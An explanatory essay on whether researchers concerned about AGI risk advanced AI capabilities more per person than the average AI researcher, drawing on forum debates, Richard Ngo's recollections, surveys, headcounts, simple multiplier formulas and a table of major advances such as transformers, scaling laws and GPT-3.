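# Have researchers concerned about AGI advanced AI capabilities more than the average AI researcher?

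## What is being claimed, and about whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A small community of researchers, writers and donors took AGI seriously well before most of the AI field did, and worried that it could lead to catastrophe. Much of today's work on AI safety, and on AI alignment in particular (getting AI systems to do what people intend), grew out of that worry. Some members now argue that the community did far more per person to advance AI than the average AI researcher did, and so hastened the technology it feared.

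The argument came up on 30 April and 1 May 2021, when Paul Christiano answered readers' questions in *AMA* (2021) on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. Christiano had recently left OpenAI, where he had managed the alignment team, and was starting the Alignment Research Center. One reader asked him to suppose that in a hundred years his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. He listed five possibilities in rough order of plausibility, and the last was that his alignment work had significantly hastened the arrival of dangerous AI.

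Christiano also doubted that people often change the world a great deal by accident. Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast, objected that well-meaning people in AI had set out to do something useful and had run a serious risk of doing harm, so people in the field should watch for such harms. Christiano answered that he was not trying to push AI forward, and that even if he tried full-time, he would be "a small part of that effort", whereas he made up a much larger fraction of the work that people would be sad to lose if the field went faster. He added that this reasoning would fail if alignment work wasn't really helping much, but then he would have more important reasons not to do it.

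One replier disputed the "small part", arguing that if the safety community is broadly right about AI, then it is right about some important features of AI development that the rest of the machine learning field gets surprisingly wrong. In that case, the replier wrote, its members might be "able to contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field". Later forum commenters attribute the reply to Beth Barnes. *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) introduces her as co-founder and head of research at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and as a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind. The attribution is second-hand, but the argument does not depend on it. The replier hedged with a "maybe", granted that Christiano's overall point still stood, and added that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine learning researchers. The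 thread contains no answer from him.

Others have since made the claim much more strongly. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), two users of the LessWrong forum, habryka and Ben Pace, wrote that the alignment, effective altruism and rationality communities played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", that is, on how soon AGI arrives. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, goes further. He writes that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the frontier of AI over the past decade, to the point where the line between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. His account is partly a memoir, and many of its steps rest on his recollection or on what he understood colleagues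 to be doing.

Whether the acceleration was bad is a separate question. Ngo says he is not confident that it was. The economist Tyler Cowen accepted that the communities had been remarkably influential and congratulated them on it.

### Measuring a contribution

Capabilities progress means growth in what AI systems can do, whether from better algorithms, more computing power, more data or better engineering. The definition is deliberately broad, so someone who persuades an investor to pay for a larger training run contributes to capabilities progress even without writing any code.

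A person's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. Suppose a researcher publishes a method one week before a rival would have. The researcher gets the citations but has moved the field forward by about a week. Citation counts and lists of famous papers therefore record who did the work, but it is harder to establish what the field would have lacked without those researchers.

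The claim at issue also needs a rate. A group's per-head multiple is its contribution per person divided by that of the average AI researcher, or equivalently:

multiple = (group's share of progress) ÷ (group's share of researchers)

If 1% of researchers account for 10% of progress, their multiple is 10. The 2021 reply amounts to saying that the safety community's multiple may be well above 1, without giving a figure. This is compatible with Christiano's remark, which concerned one person's share of total progress rather than the rate per researcher. In a field of 20,000 people, one researcher with a multiple of 20 still accounts for only 0.1% of progress, which is "a small part". Evidence for a high multiple therefore does not by itself refute him.

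A community of researchers can speed up AI progress even if no single team in it makes much difference. If any one of three teams could have produced a result, removing one team changes little, and each can truthfully say that someone else would have done it. Removing all three might delay the result by years. Ngo thinks something like this happened with the launch of ChatGPT. He expects that the team told itself that someone else would launch such a product if it did not, and he points out that the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and reasoned the same way.

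### Taking AGI seriously and fearing it

Many arguments on this subject conflate two groups. An AGI-focused researcher treats AGI as a realistic goal or prospect and works with it in mind. An AGI-concerned researcher is an AGI-focused researcher who also thinks that AGI could be catastrophic.

DeepMind, Google's AI company, offers an example of each. Ngo recalls that when he arrived in 2018, Shane Legg, one of its founders, had recently set up two teams. The AGI team, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", trained AI systems to control avatars in simulated worlds, by analogy with how humans evolved. The technical AGI safety team worked on the risks. Both stood out within the company for how seriously they took AGI, but only the safety team's job was based on the premise that AGI might be dangerous. The people were harder to separate than the jobs, since Legg himself had given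 talks warning of the risk before he co-founded DeepMind.

Evidence about AGI-focused researchers as a group doesn't settle the claim about AGI-concerned ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 AGI-focused researchers are concerned, and that the average multiple across all 100 is 10. The concerned researchers could then have an average multiple of 1 and the others about 14, or the concerned could have 31 and the others 1. Telling these cases apart requires comparing concerned researchers with unconcerned ones who took AGI just as seriously.

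Concern about AGI could lead researchers either to hold back or to speed up capabilities work. Ngo credits Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, with choosing not to release its model Claude before ChatGPT came out. Ngo also describes safety-minded people who defended rapid progress by arguing that it would use up the easy gains early and so make later jumps smaller and less dangerous.

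It is also hard to decide who counts as AGI-concerned, and in a small group a few people can change the result. John Schulman co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential agenda for the field, but at OpenAI he worked mainly on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), where he pioneered the algorithm PPO. Ngo describes him as sympathetic enough to safety to sign the paper. Whether that makes him AGI-concerned determines whether PPO, a major technical advance, counts toward the group's record. A fair count must also classify people by what they believed before they did the work. Otherwise it would credit the group with advances by people who joined it only after their own success convinced them that AGI was close.

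### Routes from concern to capabilities

The most discussed route is spillover, meaning capability gains from research meant to improve safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Another is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman explaining that it might count as alignment work because, roughly, a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several alignment-minded researchers joined the project. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code.

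Direct capabilities work, by contrast, produces a more capable system, whatever people's reasons for building it. Dario Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems* and now the head of Anthropic, led OpenAI's effort to scale the training of its language model GPT-3 up to 10,000 processors. According to Ngo, he did this partly because he thought better safety research required more capable models. He may well have sincerely believed that, but the effort produced a larger model, so it counts as direct capabilities work rather than a spillover.

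Finally, people can found, fund or staff organisations where others do the research. The passage from habryka and Pace is largely about this route. It may be the largest of the three, since a company multiplies the efforts of everyone it hires. It is also the hardest to measure, since doing so requires guessing what the same money and staff would otherwise have done.

Keeping the routes separate helps avoid double counting. If the community gets credit for helping to found OpenAI, and through that for everything OpenAI built, then listing GPT-3 again under Amodei's name counts the same progress twice. The routes also have different practical implications. Knowing that the community sped up AI mainly by starting companies is little help in deciding whether to publish a safety paper.

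### More than whom?

Comparing AGI-concerned researchers with the average AI researcher can show whether they advanced capabilities more per head than the field as a whole, but not why. The 2021 reply depends on a different comparison, with researchers who had the same talent, training and opportunities but lack the belief and never gave AGI much thought, because its explanation is that the concerned researchers were right about something that others get wrong.

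Suppose the average AI researcher produces one unit of progress a year. Suppose also that the safety community attracts only exceptionally strong researchers, who produce ten units each, and that equally strong researchers who work on machine translation and have no interest in AGI also produce ten. The claim is then true if safety researchers are compared with the average researcher, since they produce ten times as much, but false if they are compared with equally strong researchers, who produce the same amount. Concern about AGI would not have raised their output, because the community would have recruited people who were going to be that productive anyway.

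The belief can also raise a person's output and still leave it below the field's average. Ngo says that DeepMind's AGI safety team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds. Such a recruit might produce 0.8 units with the belief and only 0.4 without it.

### The standing of AGI before 2015

All of this matters more because surviving recollections suggest that AGI was an unusual research goal in the early 2010s, so concerned researchers may have been a large share of the few people pursuing it. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, told Bloomberg that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he said he wanted to start an AGI effort. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*, adds that Altman remembered the pursuit as "cancelable",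 something that could ruin a career. Altman is not a neutral source, since this account makes him a pioneer.

But Ngo, who is now one of his harsher critics, describes much the same attitude at DeepMind several years later. The AGI team there consisted mostly of research engineers, because few research scientists wanted to focus on AGI. In 2019 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at the company, gave its safety team a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at DeepMind except Legg sympathized with that view.

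Neither man gives a headcount, which matters because a small group's multiple is very sensitive to its size. The same body of work gives a multiple four times as high if 50 people did it as if 200 did.

### Why the answer matters to safety researchers

For people deciding whether to do safety research, or whether to publish it, the multiple is one of the inputs to the calculation Christiano sketched. If, for illustration, there are 30,000 AI researchers and 300 of them work on safety, one safety researcher contributes 1/300 of all safety work. If the spillover from that person's work speeds up AI half as much as an average AI researcher does, it contributes 1/60,000 of all capabilities progress, a share 200 times smaller. If safety researchers are unusually good at advancing capabilities and the spillover is 20 times larger, the ratio falls from 200 to 10. Christiano's conclusion still holds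 if all safety work does about as much good as all capabilities progress does harm, but with far less room for error. It fails if the good is less than a tenth of the harm.

Publishing a result adds to the spillover because others can then use it. Before he left OpenAI, Amodei released the company's paper on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training computation. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to make academic researchers aware that AGI was plausible, but he is unsure what to conclude from this because he generally supports scientific openness.

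Ngo distrusts all calculations of this kind. He compares them to an investor's plan to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts, because both depend on closely entangled decisions that other people are making at the same time. He advises researchers to choose as if they were deciding for a much wider range of people than themselves. One of his reasons is very close to the 2021 reply. He argues that people who are right about the risk from AGI tend to be right about other things too, so their work may have much more impact than the work of others.

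## Why an unusual belief about AGI might raise a researcher's output

The 2021 reply to Christiano suggested that safety researchers might have a high multiple because they were right about something that most of the field had wrong. The argument is that a true but uncommon belief about AI makes certain projects look worthwhile to the people who hold it, while others leave those projects alone. Someone who joins a neglected project adds more than someone who joins a crowded one, so the believers get more done per person, even if they are no more talented than anyone else.

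If an unusual belief about AGI leads researchers to a neglected direction, diminishing returns could explain much of the rise in their output. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally talented researchers, with 990 in a popular direction and 10 in a neglected one, and each direction's output grows with the square root of the number of people in it. The popular direction then yields about 31.5 units a year, or 0.032 per person. The neglected direction yields about 3.2 units, or 0.32 per person. Each person in the neglected direction produces about ten times as much as each person in the popular one, only because the ten have the easy problems to themselves.

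The advantage disappears if a unit of output in the neglected direction advances AI capabilities only a tenth as much as a unit in the popular one. It also disappears if people switch directions until each has 500 people. So the believers have an advantage only if they are right that their direction is valuable and the rest of the field keeps ignoring it.

The first people to work on a neglected idea don't always achieve the most per person, because some projects can make little progress until someone raises enough money. OpenAI needed thousands of processors to train GPT-3, so ten people who foresaw the value of such a model but had no money could have done little about it. On projects like that, a belief about AGI might matter mainly because it persuades founders and investors.

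### Right about the danger, or right about the method?

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive and which methods will achieve it guide a researcher's choice of capabilities project. A researcher can be right that AGI is dangerous but wrong about those methods. Concern about danger alone is a reason to work on safety or to stay out of AI.

People could take AGI very seriously for years without working on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which came to dominate the field and produced GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which dates from 2000 and is one of the oldest organisations concerned with the danger of AGI, specialised in agent foundations, roughly the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. This choice is only indirect evidence of what MIRI expected from deep learning, since a group could expect the method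 to succeed and still think that safety required more basic theory. One LessWrong commenter wrote in 2024 that most alignment research from before large language models was too ungrounded to help even with alignment. If that is right, such research can hardly have done much for capabilities, at least directly.

More recent safety researchers seem more inclined than their colleagues to believe that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Asked to rate that claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. However, at most about ten safety researchers took part, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. They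 also answered after language models had become a commercial success, so their replies can't show what such people believed in 2012 or 2015.

In the same survey, safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with standard machine learning concepts, especially the harder ones. The sample is small, so the difference may mean little, but it gives a reason to doubt that people who hold the belief generally understand the technology better.

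Hindsight also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Scientific fields contain many minority beliefs, most of them probably wrong, and researchers who pursue a neglected direction because of a wrong belief usually find that others had good reason to avoid it. We pay attention to the early believers in AGI partly because AI has since advanced so quickly. A fair test would compare the field's average output with the later output of everyone who held an unusual belief about AI in, say, 2010, including those who pursued methods that failed.

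### Getting from a direction to a result

A researcher who is right about where to look still has most of the work to do. Several commenters made this point in 2024, after *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) urged alignment researchers to keep nearly all their findings among trusted colleagues. They thought Leake greatly overestimated how much an idea is worth by itself.

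One writer said it is very hard to come up with ideas that help capabilities much. In this writer's view, researchers see far more ideas than they can try, so they ignore most unless someone produces strong experimental evidence or a respected researcher vouches for them. If so, knowledge of which ideas are correct is scarce.

Another commenter argued from the history of deep learning that capabilities work is mostly running experiments, and that insight contributed less to past advances than newcomers tend to assume. Batch normalisation and Adam, two widely used techniques for training neural networks, arguably succeeded for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave, while much ingenious work on Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters, proved almost useless. The commenter also mentioned, without endorsing it, the counterargument that if the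 field spends too much time tinkering and too little thinking, people who think carefully could have an outsized effect on capabilities even when they aren't trying to advance them.

These comments weaken the case that essays and theoretical work on AGI sped up the technology, but they do less to weaken the case that people inside well-funded laboratories did. A belief about AGI may have mattered most for the most expensive experiments. Somebody will try an experiment that costs a few hundred dollars whatever they believe about AGI, but one that costs millions needs someone confident enough to commit the money before the result is in. A person who expects larger models to lead towards AGI has more reason to commit it than a person who expects the gains from larger models to stop.

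### Can work aimed at safety outdo work aimed at capabilities?

Leake argued for secrecy partly because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they have far more resources. A published finding therefore mostly reaches people who will use it to build more powerful systems. Leake added that if alignment researchers tend to reason better, they are more likely to already have the insights they need, so publication would help capabilities researchers more.

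A commenter argued that secrecy would greatly reduce safety research while preventing only a small speedup in capabilities. More than ten times as many people seem to be working on capabilities as on safety. Assuming for simplicity that both groups are equally able, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10% if every safety researcher switched to capabilities full-time. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this halved their productivity, the world would lose half of its safety research.

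The assumption of equal ability matters a lot because it is close to the point in dispute. With ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, moving all the safety researchers to capabilities work would add about 10% to capabilities research if each is worth one capabilities researcher, and about 100% if each is worth ten. The commenter acknowledged that the case for publishing less might hold if safety researchers were much better at capabilities work.

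Someone replied that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size. Their example was RLHF, which they said let OpenAI turn "weird text predictors" into a generally useful product. The first commenter was sceptical of the example. They argued that safety research could speed up AI substantially only if it did more for profit and capability than research aimed solely at them, and they didn't believe that it does.

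This seems right as a default, since people who aim at a target usually hit it more often than people aiming at something else. But the neglected-belief argument implies that the field was aiming at the wrong target. If most AI researchers in 2015 were trying to improve results on narrow tasks, then "research aimed at capabilities" mostly meant work on those tasks, and a safety researcher asking how to control a very general system might have found something the others weren't looking for. Whether this happened is a historical question. Another commenter in the thread believed that alignment work had produced very few capabilities insights, and possibly none.

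The sceptic conceded it was plausible that people interested in safety had substantially hastened AI and might still be doing so, but through direct capabilities work, which they took up "for various reasons". Another commenter, who defended publishing, made a similar exception for alignment people who work directly on capabilities, and said they should stop. Both thought Leake was wrong about spillover from safety research, but neither disputed the claim about the community's total effect. Their position is compatible with AGI-concerned researchers having advanced capabilities many times as much per head as the average AI researcher, as long as most of that effect comes from those who built models or companies.

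### Has the advantage faded?

If the advantage came from a belief that few people shared, it should shrink as the belief spreads. In 2026, commenters on LessWrong argued about whether this had happened.

One commenter accepted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and an early writer on the dangers of AGI, had probably hastened its arrival. Yudkowsky wrote about AGI at length in 2008, when hardly anyone took it seriously, so his writing made up a much larger share of the discussion than it would now. He also had an unusually large audience of talented people who could work on AI. By 2026, the commenter argued, the idea of AGI was already widespread, and many employees of the leading labs took it seriously without any help from the safety community.

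The other participant answered that this might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. The participant said the two companies account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress and have very close ties to safety researchers.

The first commenter thought it natural that members of the safety community helped to create the AGI companies, because most machine learning researchers dismissed AGI. In the commenter's view, the community therefore did a fairly small fraction of all capabilities work but a much larger fraction of the work done by people who took AGI seriously. Now that plenty of other people take AGI seriously, the commenter expected that one more person convinced by a friend to work on safety would accelerate AI much less. The commenter admitted that this was not clear-cut and asked for theoretical arguments or data that might show otherwise.

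In reply, the participant disputed that taking AGI seriously is what matters, and distinguished people who try to think for themselves from people who follow prestige and social incentives. On this view, independent thinkers work out a conceptual roadmap of advanced AI, and many of them then build what is on it. The participant thought that most machine learning researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, and expected them to be much less inventive about what comes next. As evidence, the participant claimed that most researchers, even at DeepMind and OpenAI, still don't take superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) seriously. The participant said that Anthropic's staff do, and thought this had helped the company catch up with its rivals from far behind, and arguably overtake them.

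If the advantage has faded, the community's multiple should fall as more of the field takes AGI seriously, much as the ten people in the model above lose their advantage when others join them. A newcomer to AI safety in 2026 should then speed up AI no more than any other researcher with the same skills, and probably less if the newcomer's work is aimed at safety. AGI-concerned researchers should also advance capabilities no more than unconcerned researchers who take AGI just as seriously.

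If independent thinkers still set the direction of AI research, a small number of them should continue to contribute many times more than the average researcher, because they will have moved on to the next idea that others find too strange to discuss. Researchers who adopted AGI as a goal only once it became respectable should not have this advantage. Companies whose staff take recursive self-improvement seriously should pull ahead of equally well-funded companies whose staff don't.

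Both views fit the history up to about 2020, so that history doesn't show which is right. Anthropic's example doesn't either, because some of its founders had just trained GPT-3, and that expertise would have helped them whatever they thought about superintelligence. A better test would be to list now the ideas that AGI-concerned researchers take seriously and most of the field dismisses, then record who acts on them first and whether the ideas work.

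Surveys show that expecting rapid AI progress has become normal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. More recently, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more.

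Belief in AGI is less widespread than familiarity with the idea. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce it. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a high bar that would have made some respondents more doubtful. About two-thirds of them were academics, whereas the claim in the 2026 exchange was mainly about the leading labs. The answers suggest that only a minority in university departments held the belief well after everyone there was familiar with it, which gives some support to the distinction between talking about AGI and acting on it.

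### From output per person to a share of progress

A simple formula turns differences in output per person into a share of total progress. Let p be the group's share of all AI researchers, and let m be the average output of its members divided by the average output of everyone else. If each person outside the group produces one unit, the group produces pm units for every 1 − p units from the others. Therefore:

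group's share of progress = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

If a group makes up 1% of researchers, its share is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%, when m is 10, and 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.99), or about 23%, when m is 30.

The number m differs from the per-head multiple, which compares the group with the average for the whole field, including the group itself. The group's own output raises that average, so the multiple is about 9 when m is 10 and about 23 when m is 30.

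This share usually exceeds the group's counterfactual contribution, because other people would have done some of the same work. Suppose the 1% with m = 30 had never entered the field and nobody had taken up their projects. The field would have lost 23% of its output and, at a constant pace, would have needed 13 years to cover what took ten. In reality, others would have taken their jobs, funding and computing power, and would have reached some of the same results a little later. If this made up four-fifths of the loss, the field would have lost less than 5% of its output, and the delay would have been about six months instead of three years, even though the group's share of progress is 23% in both cases.

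If belief in AGI was rare, few other researchers would have been ready to take over the believers' projects. The neglect that raised the believers' output would therefore also have made them harder to replace, though how quickly others would have filled the gap is an empirical question. As the belief spread, both effects should have weakened, so the believers' counterfactual contribution probably fell faster than their share of the work.

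The loss from removing the group could even exceed the group's share if its ideas made other researchers more productive, as the roadmap view implies. Removing the group would then also reduce those researchers' output, which the formula credits to them.

### How many people are in the group?

The formula requires a value for p, and the available counts differ widely. According to one tally, AI safety organisations had about 300 full-time equivalents doing technical research in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Staff working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters rose from about 100 to about 500 over the same period. A safety researcher in academia objected that the tally missed several Chinese groups and many people whose organisations don't describe themselves as working on AI safety. The tally's compiler agreed that many people outside AI safety organisations contribute to the field.

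The total number of AI researchers is harder to pin down, because "AI researcher" could mean an author at a leading conference, an engineer at an AI company or anyone who publishes on AI. The 600 technical safety researchers make up 2% of the total if it is 30,000 and 0.6% if it is 100,000.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI research papers concerned safety. The figure was 5% for American papers published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% for Chinese research. The Georgetown researchers defined safety more broadly than existential risk, which means many of these papers have nothing to do with AGI.

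The best available figure for the share of staff working on safety at the leading companies comes from a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson. The labs declined to give staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public material. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered another number.

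Counts of safety staff seem to differ more because of definitions than because of counting errors. The 2025 tally listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, and Glass.ai found 119 some months later. Anthropic may have hired quickly in between, but Glass.ai also counted people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, some of whom may have no particular views about AGI.

Surveys of opinion give much larger figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in the survey of 2,778 AI authors put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. In Field's smaller sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This agreement can be shallow. In the same sample, 43% said such risks are generally overstated, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence,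 the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction but works only on medical imaging, without AGI in mind, is not an AGI-concerned researcher in the sense used here, so the survey percentages are best read as upper bounds on the share of researchers who are.

The definition of the group limits how high its multiple can be. No group can produce more than 100% of progress, so a group that makes up a share p of researchers cannot have a multiple above 1 ÷ p.

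| How the group is measured | p | Share of progress if m = 10 | Share of progress if m = 30 | Highest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 9% | 23% | 100 |
| Safety papers among AI papers | 2% | 17% | 38% | 50 |
| Safety staff at four leading labs | 3.4% | 26% | 51% | 29 |
| AI authors who see at least a 10% chance of extinction-level outcomes (low estimate) | 37.8% | 86% | 95% | 2.6 |

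If everyone in the last row counts as concerned, the group can't have contributed more than 2.6 times as much per person as the average researcher, even if it produced all the progress. The claim that concerned researchers did "far more" only makes sense for a much narrower group.

The choice of year also matters, because the claim is largely about work done in the 2010s, when the group was tiny. The 2025 tally lists only five technical safety groups or individual researchers active by 2015, with a total of 56 people. It uses one staff figure per organisation for every year, so the true number in 2015 was probably lower. The group has since grown quickly, and one review of hiring in the field contains a forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships in 2026 alone. An average over everyone who has ever joined would mix a few early members, who may have had very high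 multiples, with thousands of newcomers who have had little time to affect anything.

The headcount has to cover the same people whose work is being credited. Safety headcounts leave out concerned people who founded companies or trained large models, and those people are responsible for most of the achievements that the claim relies on. Suppose that all AGI-concerned researchers together produced 20% of progress. Dividing that share by the 1% of the field who hold safety jobs gives a multiple of 20. If just as many concerned researchers hold capabilities jobs, the group is 2% of the field and its multiple is 10.

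## Who made the main technical advances, and why

The AGI-concerned group's share of progress depends on what its members did, not just how many there were. The table below lists eight advances behind today's language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, and the motives the developers gave when they published.

| Advance | What it does | Who made it | Stated motive | Nearest similar work |
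|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Processes all the words of a passage at once and learns which words matter to which others | Eight authors, Google | Better machine translation with less training time | Facebook's convolutional translation model (2017), which also handled words in parallel |
| Mixture-of-experts for language models (2017) | Uses only a few parts of a large model for each word, which saves computation | Noam Shazeer and colleagues, Google | Larger models at little extra cost | Academic work on the same idea since 1991 |
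| Generative pre-training (2018) | Trains a model to predict the next word in ordinary text, then adapts it to particular tasks | Alec Radford and three colleagues, OpenAI | Use plentiful raw text where examples labelled by people are scarce | ULMFiT (2018), which took a similar approach with an older kind of network |
| Scaling laws (2020) | Predict a model's error from its size, data and training computation | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, OpenAI | Measure how performance depends on each of these | Baidu's study of training data and error (2017) |
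| GPT-3 (2020) | Attempts new tasks after a few examples in its prompt, with no further training | Tom Brown and 30 colleagues, OpenAI | One model for many tasks | Microsoft's Turing-NLG (2020), about a tenth of the size |
| Compute-optimal training, or "Chinchilla" (2022) | Splits extra computation evenly between a larger model and more data | 22 authors, DeepMind | Find the best model for a fixed budget | OpenAI's scaling laws, which gave a different split |
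| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Leads a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers | Jason Wei and colleagues, Google | Better results on arithmetic and other reasoning problems | "Scratchpads" (2021), by researchers mostly at Google |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning (2024) | Rewards a model for correct answers, so that it learns to work through problems at length | OpenAI, with its model o1 | Better results in mathematics, programming and science | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 (2025) |

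Google and DeepMind produced four of these advances, and OpenAI the other four. Researchers concerned about AGI clearly led only two of the eight, the scaling laws and GPT-3. Dario Amodei, who guided both projects, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, so his concern came before both.

The transformer and generative pre-training, which later advances build on, had little to do with safety. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of RLHF, one participant described the transformer's inventors as "normal NLP researchers at Google" (NLP is natural language processing) and wrote that Alec Radford's work on pre-training had no relationship to alignment. One of Radford's co-authors was Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who took AGI very seriously, so researchers focused on AGI deserve some of the credit for pre-training, even if those concerned about its risks don't.

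The evidence that researchers who took AGI seriously contributed more than average is stronger than the evidence that researchers who feared it did. Five of the eight advances came from OpenAI or DeepMind, both of which set out to build AGI. But a company's goal is only weak evidence of what its employees believe, and Ngo remembers that few of DeepMind's scientists wanted to focus on AGI. OpenAI's o1 is especially hard to classify because the company credits it to a very large team.

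The "nearest similar work" isn't always independent. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 claimed to roughly match o1. Both models appeared months after OpenAI announced o1, so they show that others could do the same thing, but not that they would have done it without OpenAI's example.

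The table is also biased towards people who turned out to be right. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman names three foundational results from 2017: a program that played the video game Dota, a network that learned to recognise sentiment in text, and reinforcement learning from human preferences. None of them is in the table, and the Dota project contributed much less directly to today's language models than the transformer did. OpenAI also had a team that worked on a robotic hand and made slow progress at great expense.

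One way to reduce this bias is to decide how to choose the advances before looking at who made them. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) took its innovations from a survey of large language models, traced each to the earliest publication that introduced it, and recorded the authors' affiliations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Two advances make up a quarter of a list of eight, but only about 6% of a list of 36. Using such a list here would also require finding out what the people behind each innovation believed about AGI at the time, which is much harder than looking up where they worked.

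### Scaling laws

Researchers had long known that larger networks trained on more data tend to make fewer errors, but they couldn't say how many fewer. Scaling laws quantify the improvement, usually as a power law, in which multiplying an input, such as the amount of training data, by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor.

In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported scaling laws in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained leading models on portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time, and searched for the best model size at each step. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

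In all four areas, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35, so error fell more slowly than most earlier theory had predicted (−0.5 or −1). In translation the exponent was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8%. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

Baidu's researchers had commercial reasons for studying how accuracy improves with more data and computation. They wrote that the search for better designs often depends on "unreliable epiphany", and they saw adding data and computation as a safer way to improve products. If a company could predict the improvement, it could set accuracy targets, decide whether to collect more data and plan its computing systems.

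Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did a similar study of transformers at OpenAI. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and fitted power laws to model size, dataset size and computation. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one with 3 billion. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

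These gains were dependable, even if they may look small. The trends held across at least a millionfold range of computation, and details such as the number of layers in the network made little difference. Developers could therefore expect a much larger model to do better even without a new design.

Kaplan and his colleagues also concluded that developers should use additional computation mostly to make models larger. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

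The advice was wrong. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the computation should increase each by a factor of about 3.2. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of OpenAI's test models and to how the team counted parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) calculates that, at the scale of the largest models of the time, the corrected rule cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four. So the OpenAI paper encouraged developers to scale up but also led them to waste some computing power.

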